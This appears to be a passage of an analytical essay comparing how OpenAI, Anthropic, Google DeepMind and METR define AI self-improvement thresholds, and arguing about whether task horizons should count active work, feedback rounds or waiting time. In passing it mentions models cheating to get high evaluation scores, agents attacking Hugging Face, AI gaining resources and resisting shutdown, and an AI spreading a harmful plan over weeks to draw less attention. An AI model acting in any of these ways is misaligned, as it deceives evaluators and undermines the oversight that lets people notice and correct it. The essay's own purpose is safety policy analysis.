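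METR's staff spend much of the remaining time on work before and after the runs. They first set up access to the model, fix problems with its interface, and try out supporting software on a small set of tasks. For an openly available model, they also need a provider that does not keep METR's private test questions. Afterwards, they check by hand the runs in which the model may have got a high score by cheating.

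AI workers could probably take over much of this work, including restarting failed runs at night. METR is trying to make the process faster, but the possible saving is hard to estimate without a breakdown of the time spent. The final review may be the hardest part to hand over, because METR would have to rely on one AI system to judge whether another had cheated.

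## Which clock current autonomy thresholds use

In their thresholds in force in December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic consider whether AI could replace research staff, or whether AI progress has become several times faster in calendar time. None of the main company thresholds in force at that date is stated as the length of a task. METR has used both human working time and a speed-up criterion.

### OpenAI: a fifth of the time

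OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if its effect, compared with how OpenAI researchers worked in 2024, is equivalent to giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI must then apply stronger security controls.

OpenAI's Critical level is fully automated AI research, and a model can reach it by meeting either of two criteria. The first is being a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The second is causing generational improvements, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the wall-clock time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

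Only this last criterion measures time, and it uses elapsed time. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the shortened time, which implies a baseline of about 20 weeks in 2024. But the baseline depends heavily on which dates one uses. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024 and the full version on 5 December. It announced o3 on 20 December and released it on 16 April 2025.

| Start | End | Elapsed time | One fifth |
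|---|---|---|---|
| o1, full release | o3, announcement | 15 days | 3 days |
| o1, preview | o3, announcement | 99 days | 20 days |
| o1, full release | o3, release | 132 days | 26 days |
| o1, preview | o3, release | 216 days | 43 days |

The third row comes closest to OpenAI's four weeks. None of the rows shows how long the research took, because OpenAI had probably started on o3 before releasing o1.

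OpenAI separately considers "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for a serious cyberattack for example, without a person directing it. OpenAI lists this as a research category, which covers risks it does not yet understand well enough to set firm thresholds, and gives no length in hours or months.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from 15 April 2025 and still appears to be in force. OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach in a separate document on legal compliance published in May. In August, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, the company promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to revise the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the 2025 version on 1 September. Four weeks later, the company's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*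 described new rules for training runs as work in progress.

OpenAI's tests for self-improvement measure time in different ways. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a set of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments that each took experienced researchers hours to days to fix. OpenAI doesn't specify whether that time includes test runs and nights. Astra scored 78 percent, below the score OpenAI associates with the High level. In another test, an agent has five hours and one H100 chip to improve an existing model, so waiting for training uses up part of its time. A third test scores agents on how much they shorten the training of a small language model.

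### Anthropic: two years of progress in one

Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has a threshold for automated research that can be reached in two ways. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. For this, Anthropic must observe or expect twice the normal rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

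"Twice the normal rate" means as much progress in one year as would otherwise take two. The new rate has to be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without such help.

Anthropic's example starts from a year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain in total. Doubling that rate would mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year. Faster researchers can do little to speed up the growth in computing power, because chips and data centres take a long time to arrive. If computing power still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three years of normal progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one. Doubling the overall pace could therefore require tripling the pace of research on algorithms.

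Readers of an earlier version of the policy had wondered whether Anthropic meant doubling progress or doubling its researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant progress. It explained that doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double the pace. Amdahl's law implies the same when part of a project is waiting that can't be shortened.

Anthropic's old checkpoint of two-to-eight-hour tasks stopped being useful once models passed most of them. By February 2026, the threshold was the ability to automate entry-level research work. Anthropic wrote that month that it was becoming hard to rule out that a model had reached this threshold, and that ruling it out took more subjective judgement than it would like. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 rested mainly on a survey of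 16 employees.

The pace of progress is also hard to measure. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of between 1.86 and 4.28 times for its Mythos Preview model. The lower figure is just under the threshold of 2 times, and the upper one is more than double it. Different measures can also give different results for the same model. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi notes that an unreleased Anthropic model was only about a month of progress ahead on a capability index, but scored 62.8 percent on a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8 and 50.3 percent for two earlier models. thezvi suspects that Anthropic built it for specialised work, which the index would undervalue.

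On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the filing, which bases the decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, not on anything observed in current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that the company had activated part of its policy.

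The evidence from the summer put Anthropic very close to the threshold. Its August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR reviewed an unredacted copy and, Zinner reports, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. At that rate, a year brings 11 days less than two years of normal progress, and no measure of AI progress is precise enough to detect that difference. METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

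The policy allows Anthropic to act on its forecasts, so the company can respond before the faster progress appears in finished models. Anthropic has needed this flexibility, since it admitted in a filing on 2 November that it had recognised a past acceleration only afterwards. However, outsiders can't check the forecasts. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it couldn't discuss because of Anthropic's redactions.

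Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The policy lists plans such as keeping central logs of all critical AI development, having AI search those logs for security threats, and publishing risk reports that an outsider reviews. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic was also considering changes to the policy to preserve human control.

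In late November Anthropic added a safeguard that does use calendar time. For the first 14 days after training a new leading model, it will not use that model for research on more capable ones, according to The Geek's *Создатели Claude отложили обучение новой нейросети из-за опасений за безопасность*. It also postponed training its next flagship model from November to January 2027. The Geek does not connect either step to the threshold. The 14 days give people the same time to examine a model however fast AI works, but if progress runs at twice the old rate, the rest of the field advances as far in those two weeks as it used to in four.

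The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a similar pair of criteria, neither of which is defined by task length. One concerns AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates. The other concerns AI that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a comparable cost.

### METR: 20 hours and tenfold

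In November 2025, METR assessed whether OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, or the models OpenAI might develop in the following six months, could lead to a catastrophe in either of two ways. In the first, AI makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast as researchers without AI, or otherwise sets off very rapid progress. In the second, AI acquires the money and computers it needs to operate independently of people, and keeps them when people try to shut it down.

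METR started from a 50% time horizon of two hours and 42 minutes, with a confidence interval from 75 minutes to almost six hours. It then simulated many combinations of starting horizon and growth rate consistent with its data. It also allowed that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model for some time before the release. For each future date, it took the value that only 2.5% of the simulations exceeded. For April 2026, that value was 13 hours and 25 minutes.

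Other reasonable methods mostly gave upper bounds below 20 hours, and METR judged that even a 20-hour horizon would be too low for either route to catastrophe. Twenty hours is an upper bound on METR's forecast, and METR did not identify the horizon at which it would start to worry. The 20 hours are human working time, measured on tasks such as rebuilding an old browser game or making an AI service robust to hardware failures. An AI at that level would fail at least half the time on longer tasks, and would reach 80% success only on tasks of about five hours or less.

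METR had reason to think that models with long horizons are less useful in practice than those horizons suggest. In its early 2025 trial, AI tools gave experienced open-source developers little or no productivity gain, although the best models already had horizons of about an hour. Agents that solved hour-long programming problems also made disastrous mistakes when asked to stock a vending machine. However, the forecast assumed no sudden breakthrough, and METR relied on assurances from OpenAI that it could not verify.

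The argument against a tenfold speed-up is that human review takes too long. METR thinks that checking, correcting and understanding AI-written code in detail takes more than 10 percent of the time a person would have needed to write it, at least in some areas. Suppose a researcher would need 100 hours to write a program, but an AI writes it instantly and the researcher spends 12 hours reviewing it. The work is then 100/12, or about 8.3, times as fast. Amdahl's law applies here with review in place of waiting, so review time above 10 percent of the original writing time rules out a factor of ten.

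The words "at least in some areas" weaken the argument, because the limit on speedup depends on the average review time across all the work. If review takes 20 percent of the original time for half the work and 2 percent for the rest, the average is 11 percent and the limit is 9.1 times. If only a quarter of the work needs the 20 percent review, the average falls to 6.5 percent and the limit rises to 15 times.

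The limit also depends on companies choosing to have humans review the code. A company could let AI review it instead, which would remove the human time, and METR accepts that close to full automation with minimal oversight could bring a tenfold acceleration. A company that wanted to go faster would have an incentive to give up human review just when its AI systems were becoming powerful enough to require it.

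METR counts only the time people spend working. If the 100-hour program also involves 25 hours of waiting for experiments, cutting the work to 12 hours makes the researcher's part 8.3 times as fast, but the whole project falls from 125 hours to 37 and is only 3.4 times as fast. METR describes its criterion in one place as speeding up researchers and in another as accelerating AI research, which are the same only if nobody has to wait.

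By November 2026, METR was reviewing Anthropic's data on the pace of progress, including the calculation of 1.97. METR could no longer have used its older task suite to establish whether a model had passed 20 hours, because the suite was unreliable above 16 hours.

### How waiting affects each criterion

Whether a threshold counts waiting determines which AI systems can cross it. A task-length threshold depends on the work an AI can do, so how long the AI then waits for results makes little difference. A pace threshold includes every wait that slows progress, so nobody has to measure the waits separately.

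Amdahl's law gives the largest waiting share at which infinitely fast workers could still reach each speed-up. The last column assumes that waits stay the same length and projects run one after another.

| Criterion | What it counts | Largest waiting share |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 20-hour horizon | Human working time | No limit |
| Anthropic: replacing research staff | Ability to do the work, and its cost | No limit |
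| Anthropic: doubling | Progress per calendar year | 50% |
| OpenAI: one fifth of the time | Elapsed time per generation | 20% |
| METR: tenfold, for research as a whole | Pace of research | 10% |

If computing power keeps growing at its old pace and algorithmic research has to triple its speed, the largest waiting share compatible with Anthropic's doubling falls from 50 to 33 percent. The estimates Forethought collected from AI researchers implied waiting shares from about 6 to 66 percent, a range too wide to show whether any of these speed-ups is possible without shorter waits.

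Suppose a new model generation takes 20 weeks, including eight weeks of training runs, queues and safety tests that cannot overlap with anything else. An AI that did all the remaining work instantly would cut the total to eight weeks, making progress 2.5 times as fast. That would meet Anthropic's twofold criterion but not OpenAI's fivefold one, which would require a total of four weeks, so OpenAI would also have to halve the waits. The same AI would pass any task-length threshold up to the length of the work it took over.

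OpenAI's clock therefore depends on chips, queues and approvals as well as on what AI can do. OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning in the summer of 2026 would be half of a four-week generation, and its largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August. A developer that pauses for safety reasons may stay below the Critical level for longer, even though its models are no less capable. Buying more chips could also bring a developer closer to that level without improving its models' research ability. OpenAI limits this second problem by requiring that a model cause the faster progress, and Anthropic by requiring that automation plausibly explain much of it.

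A long wait does not always slow the pace. If a company had five generations in development at once, each could take 20 weeks and a new one could still appear every four weeks. Five generations are unlikely to overlap completely, since each usually builds on lessons from the last, but partial overlap is normal. OpenAI doesn't specify whether its threshold refers to the time from a project's start to its end or the time between one generation and the next.

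### The case against OpenAI's criterion

The most detailed criticism of the wall-clock criterion is *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, the forum post that proposes halting at a two-month time horizon instead. It argues that the criterion would take effect too late. The post estimates that if "several months" means six, and progress jumps straight to five times the old rate, AI would make about three years' worth of progress before OpenAI had to stop.

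The correct figure is 6 × 5 = 30 months. Six months of that progress would have happened anyway, so the extra progress is 24 months. At 20 weeks per generation, 30 months is between six and seven generations, each as large as the step from o1 to o3. If "several months" means three, the total falls to 15 months.

The post's assumption of a sudden jump lowers the estimate, however, because it leaves out some acceleration that would come before the six months begin. If the pace rose steadily from one to five times the old rate over two months, AI would make another six months of progress in that time, bringing the total to the three years that the post gives. The total would be higher still if the pace kept rising past five times the old rate, as the post predicts.

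OpenAI's other sign of the Critical level, an agent better than human research scientists, could appear earlier and doesn't require anyone to wait several months. The post dismisses this sign because it would come too late and because OpenAI names no test for "superhuman". The first objection depends on how much warning OpenAI needs. The High level is meant to provide that warning, and OpenAI writes that it will need to have made significant progress on its safety and security investments by then.

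The stronger part of the criticism is about measurement. OpenAI does not define a generational improvement, explain how to compare one release with another, or say how many months count as "several". The post points out that even for the best-studied trend, the efficiency of pretraining algorithms, Epoch AI can only place the doubling time between 4.5 and 14.3 months. The post suggests that a fivefold acceleration might go undetected within this uncertainty.

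That seems too pessimistic. The top of Epoch AI's range is 3.2 times the bottom. Suppose someone measures the pace before and after an acceleration, each time with that much uncertainty and with independent errors. A measured fivefold increase would then be compatible with a true increase of between 2.2 and 11 times. The company could be fairly sure that progress had accelerated, but not that it had accelerated more than fivefold.

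With the same uncertainty, a measured doubling could reflect anything from a slight slowdown to a 4.5-fold acceleration. The post favours Anthropic's factor of two because it gives an earlier warning, but a smaller change is harder to detect. Using the same method for both measurements would cancel some of the errors. Requiring the change to last several months also reduces the risk of a false alarm from one unusually good release, but causes the delay that the post criticises.

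The post also objects that OpenAI alone decides whether it has crossed the line. In the documentation for GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only main risk category with no outside evaluator. The same is true of the tests in the Astra system card, where SecureBio assessed biological risks and Irregular assessed hacking, but only OpenAI's own tests covered self-improvement. Independent evaluators would still need a definition of a generation before they could measure how long one takes.

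OpenAI did not reply in the discussion below the post. In September it wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. The statement implies OpenAI did not think it had reached the Critical level, which it defines as fully automated AI research, but does not address the objection about timing.

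## Whether thresholds should count waiting time

None of the main company thresholds is set as a task length, but an outside proposal is. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* recommends halting AI development when METR's 50% time horizon, measured by an independent body, passes two months. Two months is its rough estimate of how long a good researcher needs, without AI, to write a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It calls the figure "somewhat arbitrary" and says it may be too permissive, but treats making a concrete commitment in advance as the important part. However, two months can mean at least three different amounts of work, so the commitment is less concrete than it looks.

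### Three readings of two months

Two months is 1,460 calendar hours, or 334 working hours by METR's convention. If active work makes up the same share of writing the paper as it did of the twelve-week hospital program, about one-twelfth, two calendar months contain only about 121 hours of active work.

The post probably means 334 working hours, because it refers to METR's measure, but its forecast fits the calendar reading of 1,460 hours better. The forecast is that roughly two years are left to prepare, assuming that horizons double about every three and a half months. At that rate, starting from the 12 hours METR had estimated for Claude Opus 4.6, a 334-hour horizon would be 17 months away and a 1,460-hour horizon 24 months away. The forecast is too rough to settle which the post meant, but confusing working time with calendar time would explain the mismatch.

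*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the latest doubling time as 3.6 months, citing The Information's coverage of METR's November update. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The table starts from a 40-hour horizon. It also uses slower doubling times of 4.8 months, from *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies a method like METR's to other tasks, and seven months, METR's older long-run figure.

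| Reading of "two months" | Hours | Doublings from 40 hours | Months, at 3.6 per doubling | At 4.8 | At 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active work, in the hospital program's proportions | 121 | 1.6 | 5.7 | 7.7 | 11.2 |
| Working hours | 334 | 3.1 | 11.0 | 14.7 | 21.4 |
| Calendar hours | 1,460 | 5.2 | 18.7 | 24.9 | 36.3 |

The working-hours reading is 1.5 doublings above the active-work reading, and the calendar reading is another 2.1 doublings above that. At the latest pace, crossing the first gap would take 5.3 months and crossing the second would take 7.7, so a developer that chose the calendar reading would halt about 13 months later than one that chose the active-work reading.

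The pace is fairly well established for the tasks METR has measured. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the doubling time while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and it never changed by as much as 10 percent. A 10 percent change would alter either gap by less than a month. The horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would make them 2.3 times too long or too short, equivalent to 4.3 months of growth. The choice of tasks matters even more, since *WeirdML Time Horizons* puts Claude Opus 4.6 at 38 hours, three times METR's figure.

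The pace is much less certain to hold up to 1,460 hours. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* argues that later doublings may come faster, because an AI that has learned to plan, organise and remember can apply those skills to projects of any length. If each doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before, the gaps between the three readings would shrink to 4.4 and 5.2 months. METR warns that such forecasts depend heavily on how quickly the doublings speed up. In AI Futures Project's model, changing that assumption alone can move the predicted arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

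AI's time horizon may also be far shorter on real work than on the benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares benchmark-based estimates with what Google and OpenAI have published about AI use by their own staff. At an 80 percent success rate, AI could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment for unclear requests and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The benchmark-based estimates were 41 and 33 times as long. Some of the difference arises because staff who know a project work much faster than METR's contractors, but the article estimates that this explains a factor of ten at most. The remaining factor of three or four is equivalent to six or seven months of progress at the latest pace, slightly less than the gap between calendar hours and working hours. A model with a two-month horizon on METR's tasks might therefore fail most two-month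 projects inside an AI company.

There is also little agreement that two months is the right length. AI Futures Project asked forecasters what horizon an AI would need to match the best human programmers. One forecaster's average estimate was six weeks, with an 80 percent range from 16 hours to 4,000 hours, or eight doublings. Whether the threshold counts waiting time matters less than this uncertainty, but an evaluator can settle it by adding one sentence to the threshold, while narrowing the forecaster's range would take years of research.

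### The case for counting only active work

Waiting for a result takes no skill, so an AI that can set up a training run and interpret the outcome is no more capable if the run lasts three weeks instead of three days. Someone may have to monitor the run, but OpenAI's agents are already much better at monitoring runs than at launching them.

The length of a wait also depends on the institution doing the project. A training run that takes 30 days on one university's machine may take four on another's more expensive one. If the project also needs 60 hours of work, done without breaks, it lasts 780 hours at the poorer university and 156 at the richer one. With a threshold of 500 elapsed hours, an evaluator would count the ability to do the same work as dangerous at the poorer university and harmless at the richer one. A project's elapsed time also changes, with no change in the work, when a hospital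 cuts its approval time from fifteen days to five.

If the threshold included waiting time but the measurement did not, the threshold would be too high. METR's horizons measure human labour, so a 1,460-hour horizon means more than eight months of full-time work. If a NeurIPS paper takes 121 hours of active work, an AI could write one about 13 months before it reached that horizon.

Counting waits in both places would cause the opposite error. If evaluators added projects with long waits to the test suite and rated them by elapsed time, an AI that could do a day's work and then wait two months would appear to have a two-month horizon. Development would then stop for an AI with ordinary abilities. Measuring the threshold and the tasks in active hours avoids both errors.

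Counting only active work does leave out the skill of planning experiments to reduce waiting. A good researcher checks the code before starting a three-week run, because a typing mistake could waste all three weeks. The measure would include only the few minutes needed to correct the mistake.

### What a wait can add to the difficulty

A person who returns to a project after three weeks has to remember where it stood. For an AI, the length of the gap matters less, because a saved conversation is the same after three weeks as after three minutes. But a large project rarely fits in one conversation, so the agent has to rely on notes or a condensed record, and it can misread them. AI Futures Project describes how Anthropic's model Claude, playing *Pokémon*, spent hours in levels that people finish in minutes and often repeated what it had already done. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Ngo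 calls staying coherent over time a very difficult problem that people still struggle with.

These failures are real, but they depend more on how much the agent must remember than on how long it waits. Claude's failure happened while it was playing, not while it was waiting. A project with 20 hours of work and two months of waiting may need only a page of notes, while one with 300 hours of uninterrupted work may need an archive. Active hours already capture most of that difference.

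Changes in the outside world are a better reason to count waits. During a two-month wait, a rival may publish the same result or a software update may break the code. An agent that resumes its old plan without checking for such changes can do all the remaining work correctly and still fail. If something relevant changes in one month out of ten, a 12-hour project will hardly ever run into a change, but a two-month project will about 19 percent of the time. METR's tasks are mostly static, so they barely test whether an agent can handle such changes. Yet METR expected tasks to become harder when an agent has to coordinate or compete with others, in a passage that Witkin quotes.

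Waits also limit how often anyone can learn from a result. Ngo remarks that the best plans are often of the form "try X, see what happens, iterate". In two months, a worker can make hundreds of attempts if each result takes an hour, but only about four if each takes two weeks. With so few attempts, each decision has to be much better.

### Learning from slow results

Slow results may affect how well an AI learns during training as well as how it works afterwards. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy. The estimate depended heavily on what Cotra called the *effective horizon length*, which is how much experience a model must process, on average, before one can tell with a given confidence whether a small change has made it better or worse. METR's time horizon is a different measure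 that describes the tasks an AI can complete, so a model could have a long time horizon even if its developers had trained it entirely on problems with quick answers.

Cotra measured the effective horizon length in subjective seconds, where one subjective second is the amount of thinking a person does in a second. The estimate for training was

training computation = *F* × *H* × *KP<sup>α</sup>*,

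where *F* is the number of arithmetic operations the model needs per subjective second, *H* is the effective horizon length, and *P* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. *K* and *α* are constants that describe how much more experience larger models need. The computation grows in direct proportion to *H*.

Cotra's example is a model that learns unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person. Training it takes about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, assuming an effective horizon of one hour, three billion parameters and 10<sup>11</sup> operations per subjective second. That would have cost $200 million at an optimistic 2020 price. If developers could judge each change after one second of play rather than an hour, the cost under the same formula would be about $56,000.

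Cotra considered any value of *H* from one second to several years plausible for an AI that could transform the economy. The argument for a long *H* came from evolution. Natural selection probably shaped the human ability to learn new skills over many generations, each lasting months or years, so it might take a comparable amount of experience to tell which of two similar models learns better.

This supports counting waiting time less than it first appears to. Subjective seconds measure thinking, so a two-week experiment during which the model does nothing adds almost nothing to *H*. In Cotra's formula, learning requires more compute when each result takes more thinking, and the amount of thinking per result is closer to active hours per feedback round than to elapsed time.

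Cotra treated elapsed time as a separate problem. Training with horizons of several subjective years would take too long in real time, so developers would have to run the model much faster than a person thinks, with very little human interaction. A model might then do a few subjective years of work on a theorem or a novel in a few hours. Running the model faster does not speed up cell cultures or customer trials. AI Futures Project makes a similar point about founding a company, which an AI in a data centre can't practise a billion times a day. Running more copies helps only partly. If developers need the results of one batch before they can improve the model for the next, two-week waits allow 26 improvements a year and one-hour waits allow 8,760, however many copies run at once.

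A long wait could therefore be a sign that an AI has had little practice at a task. This is the best argument for counting waits, since it implies that when two projects need the same active work, the one with slower results will usually be harder for an AI. Newsroom America, relaying a report in *MIT Technology Review*, gives choosing a new research direction as an example of work that is hard to teach an AI by reinforcement learning, because success is poorly defined or slow to confirm.

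Cotra also gave several reasons why developers might get by with quick results. People can reward an early step that usually leads to a good outcome, as adults praise children for brushing their teeth long before any benefit appears. A model may also learn a general rule from short problems and apply it to long ones, as with arithmetic. Sometimes the slow lesson is simple. Cotra imagined a robot that must learn the complicated skill of moving, with feedback at every step, and also learn to keep going left, which pays off only after 10,000 steps. If *N* is how much the robot must learn about moving and *M* is how much it must learn about direction, the average horizon is roughly

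(*N* × 1 + *M* × 10,000) / (*N* + *M*).

With *N* at a million and *M* at ten, the average is 1.1 steps. OpenAI's program for the computer game *Dota 2* may have benefited from something similar. It learned to play very well with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about 20 minutes.

A commenter on Ngo's post likewise expected developers to train models mostly on short tasks, with a little practice on longer ones. Progress since then supports this view. The longest horizons rose from about an hour in early 2025 to about a working week by late 2026, far too quickly for models to have practised on many months-long projects. However, METR has measured that growth mainly on tasks where an agent can test its work immediately, so it is weak evidence about projects where each result takes weeks.

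### Time to notice and respond

Waiting time can make a project harder for an AI while making it less dangerous to other people. Suppose a harmful plan would take a person 334 hours of active work, and an AI works ten times as fast without stopping. The AI would finish in 33 hours if the plan involved no waiting, but in 1,033 hours, or 43 days, if it also involved 1,000 hours of waiting for deliveries, payments and replies. An organisation that reviews its logs once a day would have one chance to notice the faster plan before it was complete and 43 chances to notice the slower one. Some waits also let people refuse, for example when a supplier has to approve an order.

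Both plans involve the same active work, so a threshold in active hours would treat them alike. A threshold in elapsed human time would be worse, because it would rate the slow plan as the more advanced ability and allow developers to build an AI capable of the fast plan first. The slow plan's extra time helps only if someone is monitoring the AI, however, and an AI that spreads its actions over six weeks may attract less attention than one that does everything in a day.

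Calendar time matters in the same way for the pace of AI development. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez discusses METR's finding that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Rodriguez worries that each new model arrives sooner, leaving less time to check that it is safe before it helps build the next. METR's review took 11 weeks, enough time at the doubled pace for progress that would have taken 22 weeks a year earlier.

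Developers can allow for response time without changing the unit of the threshold. Suppose an AI becomes dangerous at a horizon of *h* active hours, people need *R* months to confirm the measurement and respond, and horizons double every *D* months. To leave enough time, the developer has to act when the horizon reaches

*h* × 2<sup>−*R*/*D*</sup>.

If the danger begins at a horizon of 334 hours, the response takes six months and the doubling time is 3.6 months, the developer has to start responding at 105 hours. An AI with a 40-hour horizon today would reach that point in about five months and 334 hours in about eleven. An 11-week review alone would have to begin at about 205 hours. If the doubling time shortened to 2.5 months, a six-month response would have to begin at 63 hours. Nobody knows at what horizon the danger begins, but the formula at least separates what depends on the AI from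 what depends on how fast people can react.

### Two projects that take equally long

Two invented research projects show what each clock leaves out. Both take 1,460 hours, and the worker takes no time off. In the first, a researcher spends 60 hours preparing a training run, waits 1,340 hours for it, and spends 60 hours on the analysis. The second has 20 rounds, each with six hours of work and a 67-hour run.

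| | One long run | Twenty rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 1,460 hours | 1,460 hours |
| Active work | 120 hours | 120 hours |
| Results to learn from | 1 | 20 |
| Longest wait | 1,340 hours | 67 hours |
| Elapsed time for an AI ten times as fast | 1,352 hours | 1,352 hours |

An evaluator who counts elapsed time would call the projects equally difficult, and so would one who counts active work. But they can make very different demands on an AI. Suppose the aim is to find a single design that works, and each run is an independent attempt with probability *p* of success. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

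1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

In this case, the one long run takes much better judgement than the 20 short ones, because to have an even chance of at least one success, the AI needs a 50 percent chance on the long run but only 3.4 percent on each short run.

The comparison reverses if the 20 rounds are steps that must all succeed. To have an even chance of completing them, an AI would need a success rate of 96.6 percent at each step, because 0.966 to the 20th power is about one half. More feedback rounds therefore make a project easier if they let the AI correct mistakes, but harder if a mistake in any round can ruin the project. Most real projects include both kinds of round. A researcher can usually repeat a failed experiment, but a company can't undo the release of a bad product once customers have lost patience with it.

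The 120 active hours may not be a single long task either. If the researcher could hand over each round with a page of notes, an AI that could manage only six hours of work at a time might complete all 20 rounds. An evaluator would have to know how much each round depends on earlier work before calling the project a 120-hour task.

If the researchers buy more chips and all the runs take half as long, the elapsed time for each project falls to 790 hours. An evaluator who judged difficulty by elapsed time would conclude that each project had become much easier, even though the active work, the number of results and the decisions are unchanged. Other people would have about half as long to notice what an AI was doing, which is a good reason to record elapsed time but not to treat it as a measure of ability.

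### Reporting three numbers

Evaluators could report active hours, feedback rounds and elapsed time separately instead of choosing a single measure. The two research projects would then differ in one of the three numbers, and buying chips would change only one of the others. Readers could also work out how much time a faster AI would save.

Collecting the numbers would require better records than most evaluations have. METR points out that using a time horizon to estimate how much AI speeds up research requires knowing how long people spend giving instructions to an AI, waiting for its answers, checking them and writing code themselves. It suggests using screen recordings or logs from coding tools. The same records could show when a contractor was working and when a program was running. Job schedulers already record the start and end of each run, so adding elapsed time would take almost no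 extra work for projects on shared computers.

Feedback rounds are harder to count, because people have to agree on what one is. A programmer may run a five-second test 200 times in an afternoon, and if each run counted as a round, a day of debugging would appear to have more feedback than a year of clinical research. An evaluator could count only results that take more than an hour and affect the next decision. Even then, two people reading the same log might disagree about whether a decision depended on a result.

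The largest cost would be new human timings. METR had no human timings for 26 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. At the rate METR used for the NanoGPT speedrun, $2,500 for 16 hours, one attempt at a 334-hour project would cost about $52,000. If half the attempts succeed, as they did on METR's much shorter tasks, three successful timings for each of 30 projects would cost about $9 million. Each attempt would take at least two months, and at the current pace AI horizons would grow by nearly half in that time. Paying people while they wait would add to the cost, although they could work on other projects in the meantime.

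More measures also require more tasks. METR says it has too few tasks to add more than a couple of parameters to its curve. Sorting the 31 long tasks into three levels by number of rounds and three by length of wait would leave three or four tasks in each of the nine groups, too few to tell whether slow feedback makes a task harder. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added longer tasks, but these help with this question only if their feedback is also slow.

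Some tests could take much less time because an AI does not have to sit through a wait. An evaluator could suspend an agent when it starts a three-week experiment, change a few facts in its environment, and resume it minutes later with a result obtained in advance. This would test whether the agent can pick up an old plan and notice that something has changed. It would work only for experiments whose results the evaluator already had, so an agent that designed a new experiment would get no result. It would also leave out interference from other people, which might occur during a real three-week wait.

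Even with all three numbers, developers need a rule for when to stop. Without one, a developer could point to whichever number looked safest, and the proposal would no longer commit developers in advance, which was its main attraction. Active hours are the best basis for the rule because they depend least on the developer's chips and on other people's schedules. The threshold could be a number of active hours, reduced to leave time for a response, and evaluators would have to publish the feedback rounds and elapsed time of the projects behind it. If later tests showed that agents do much worse when results are slow to arrive, evaluators could set separate limits for projects with fast and slow feedback.
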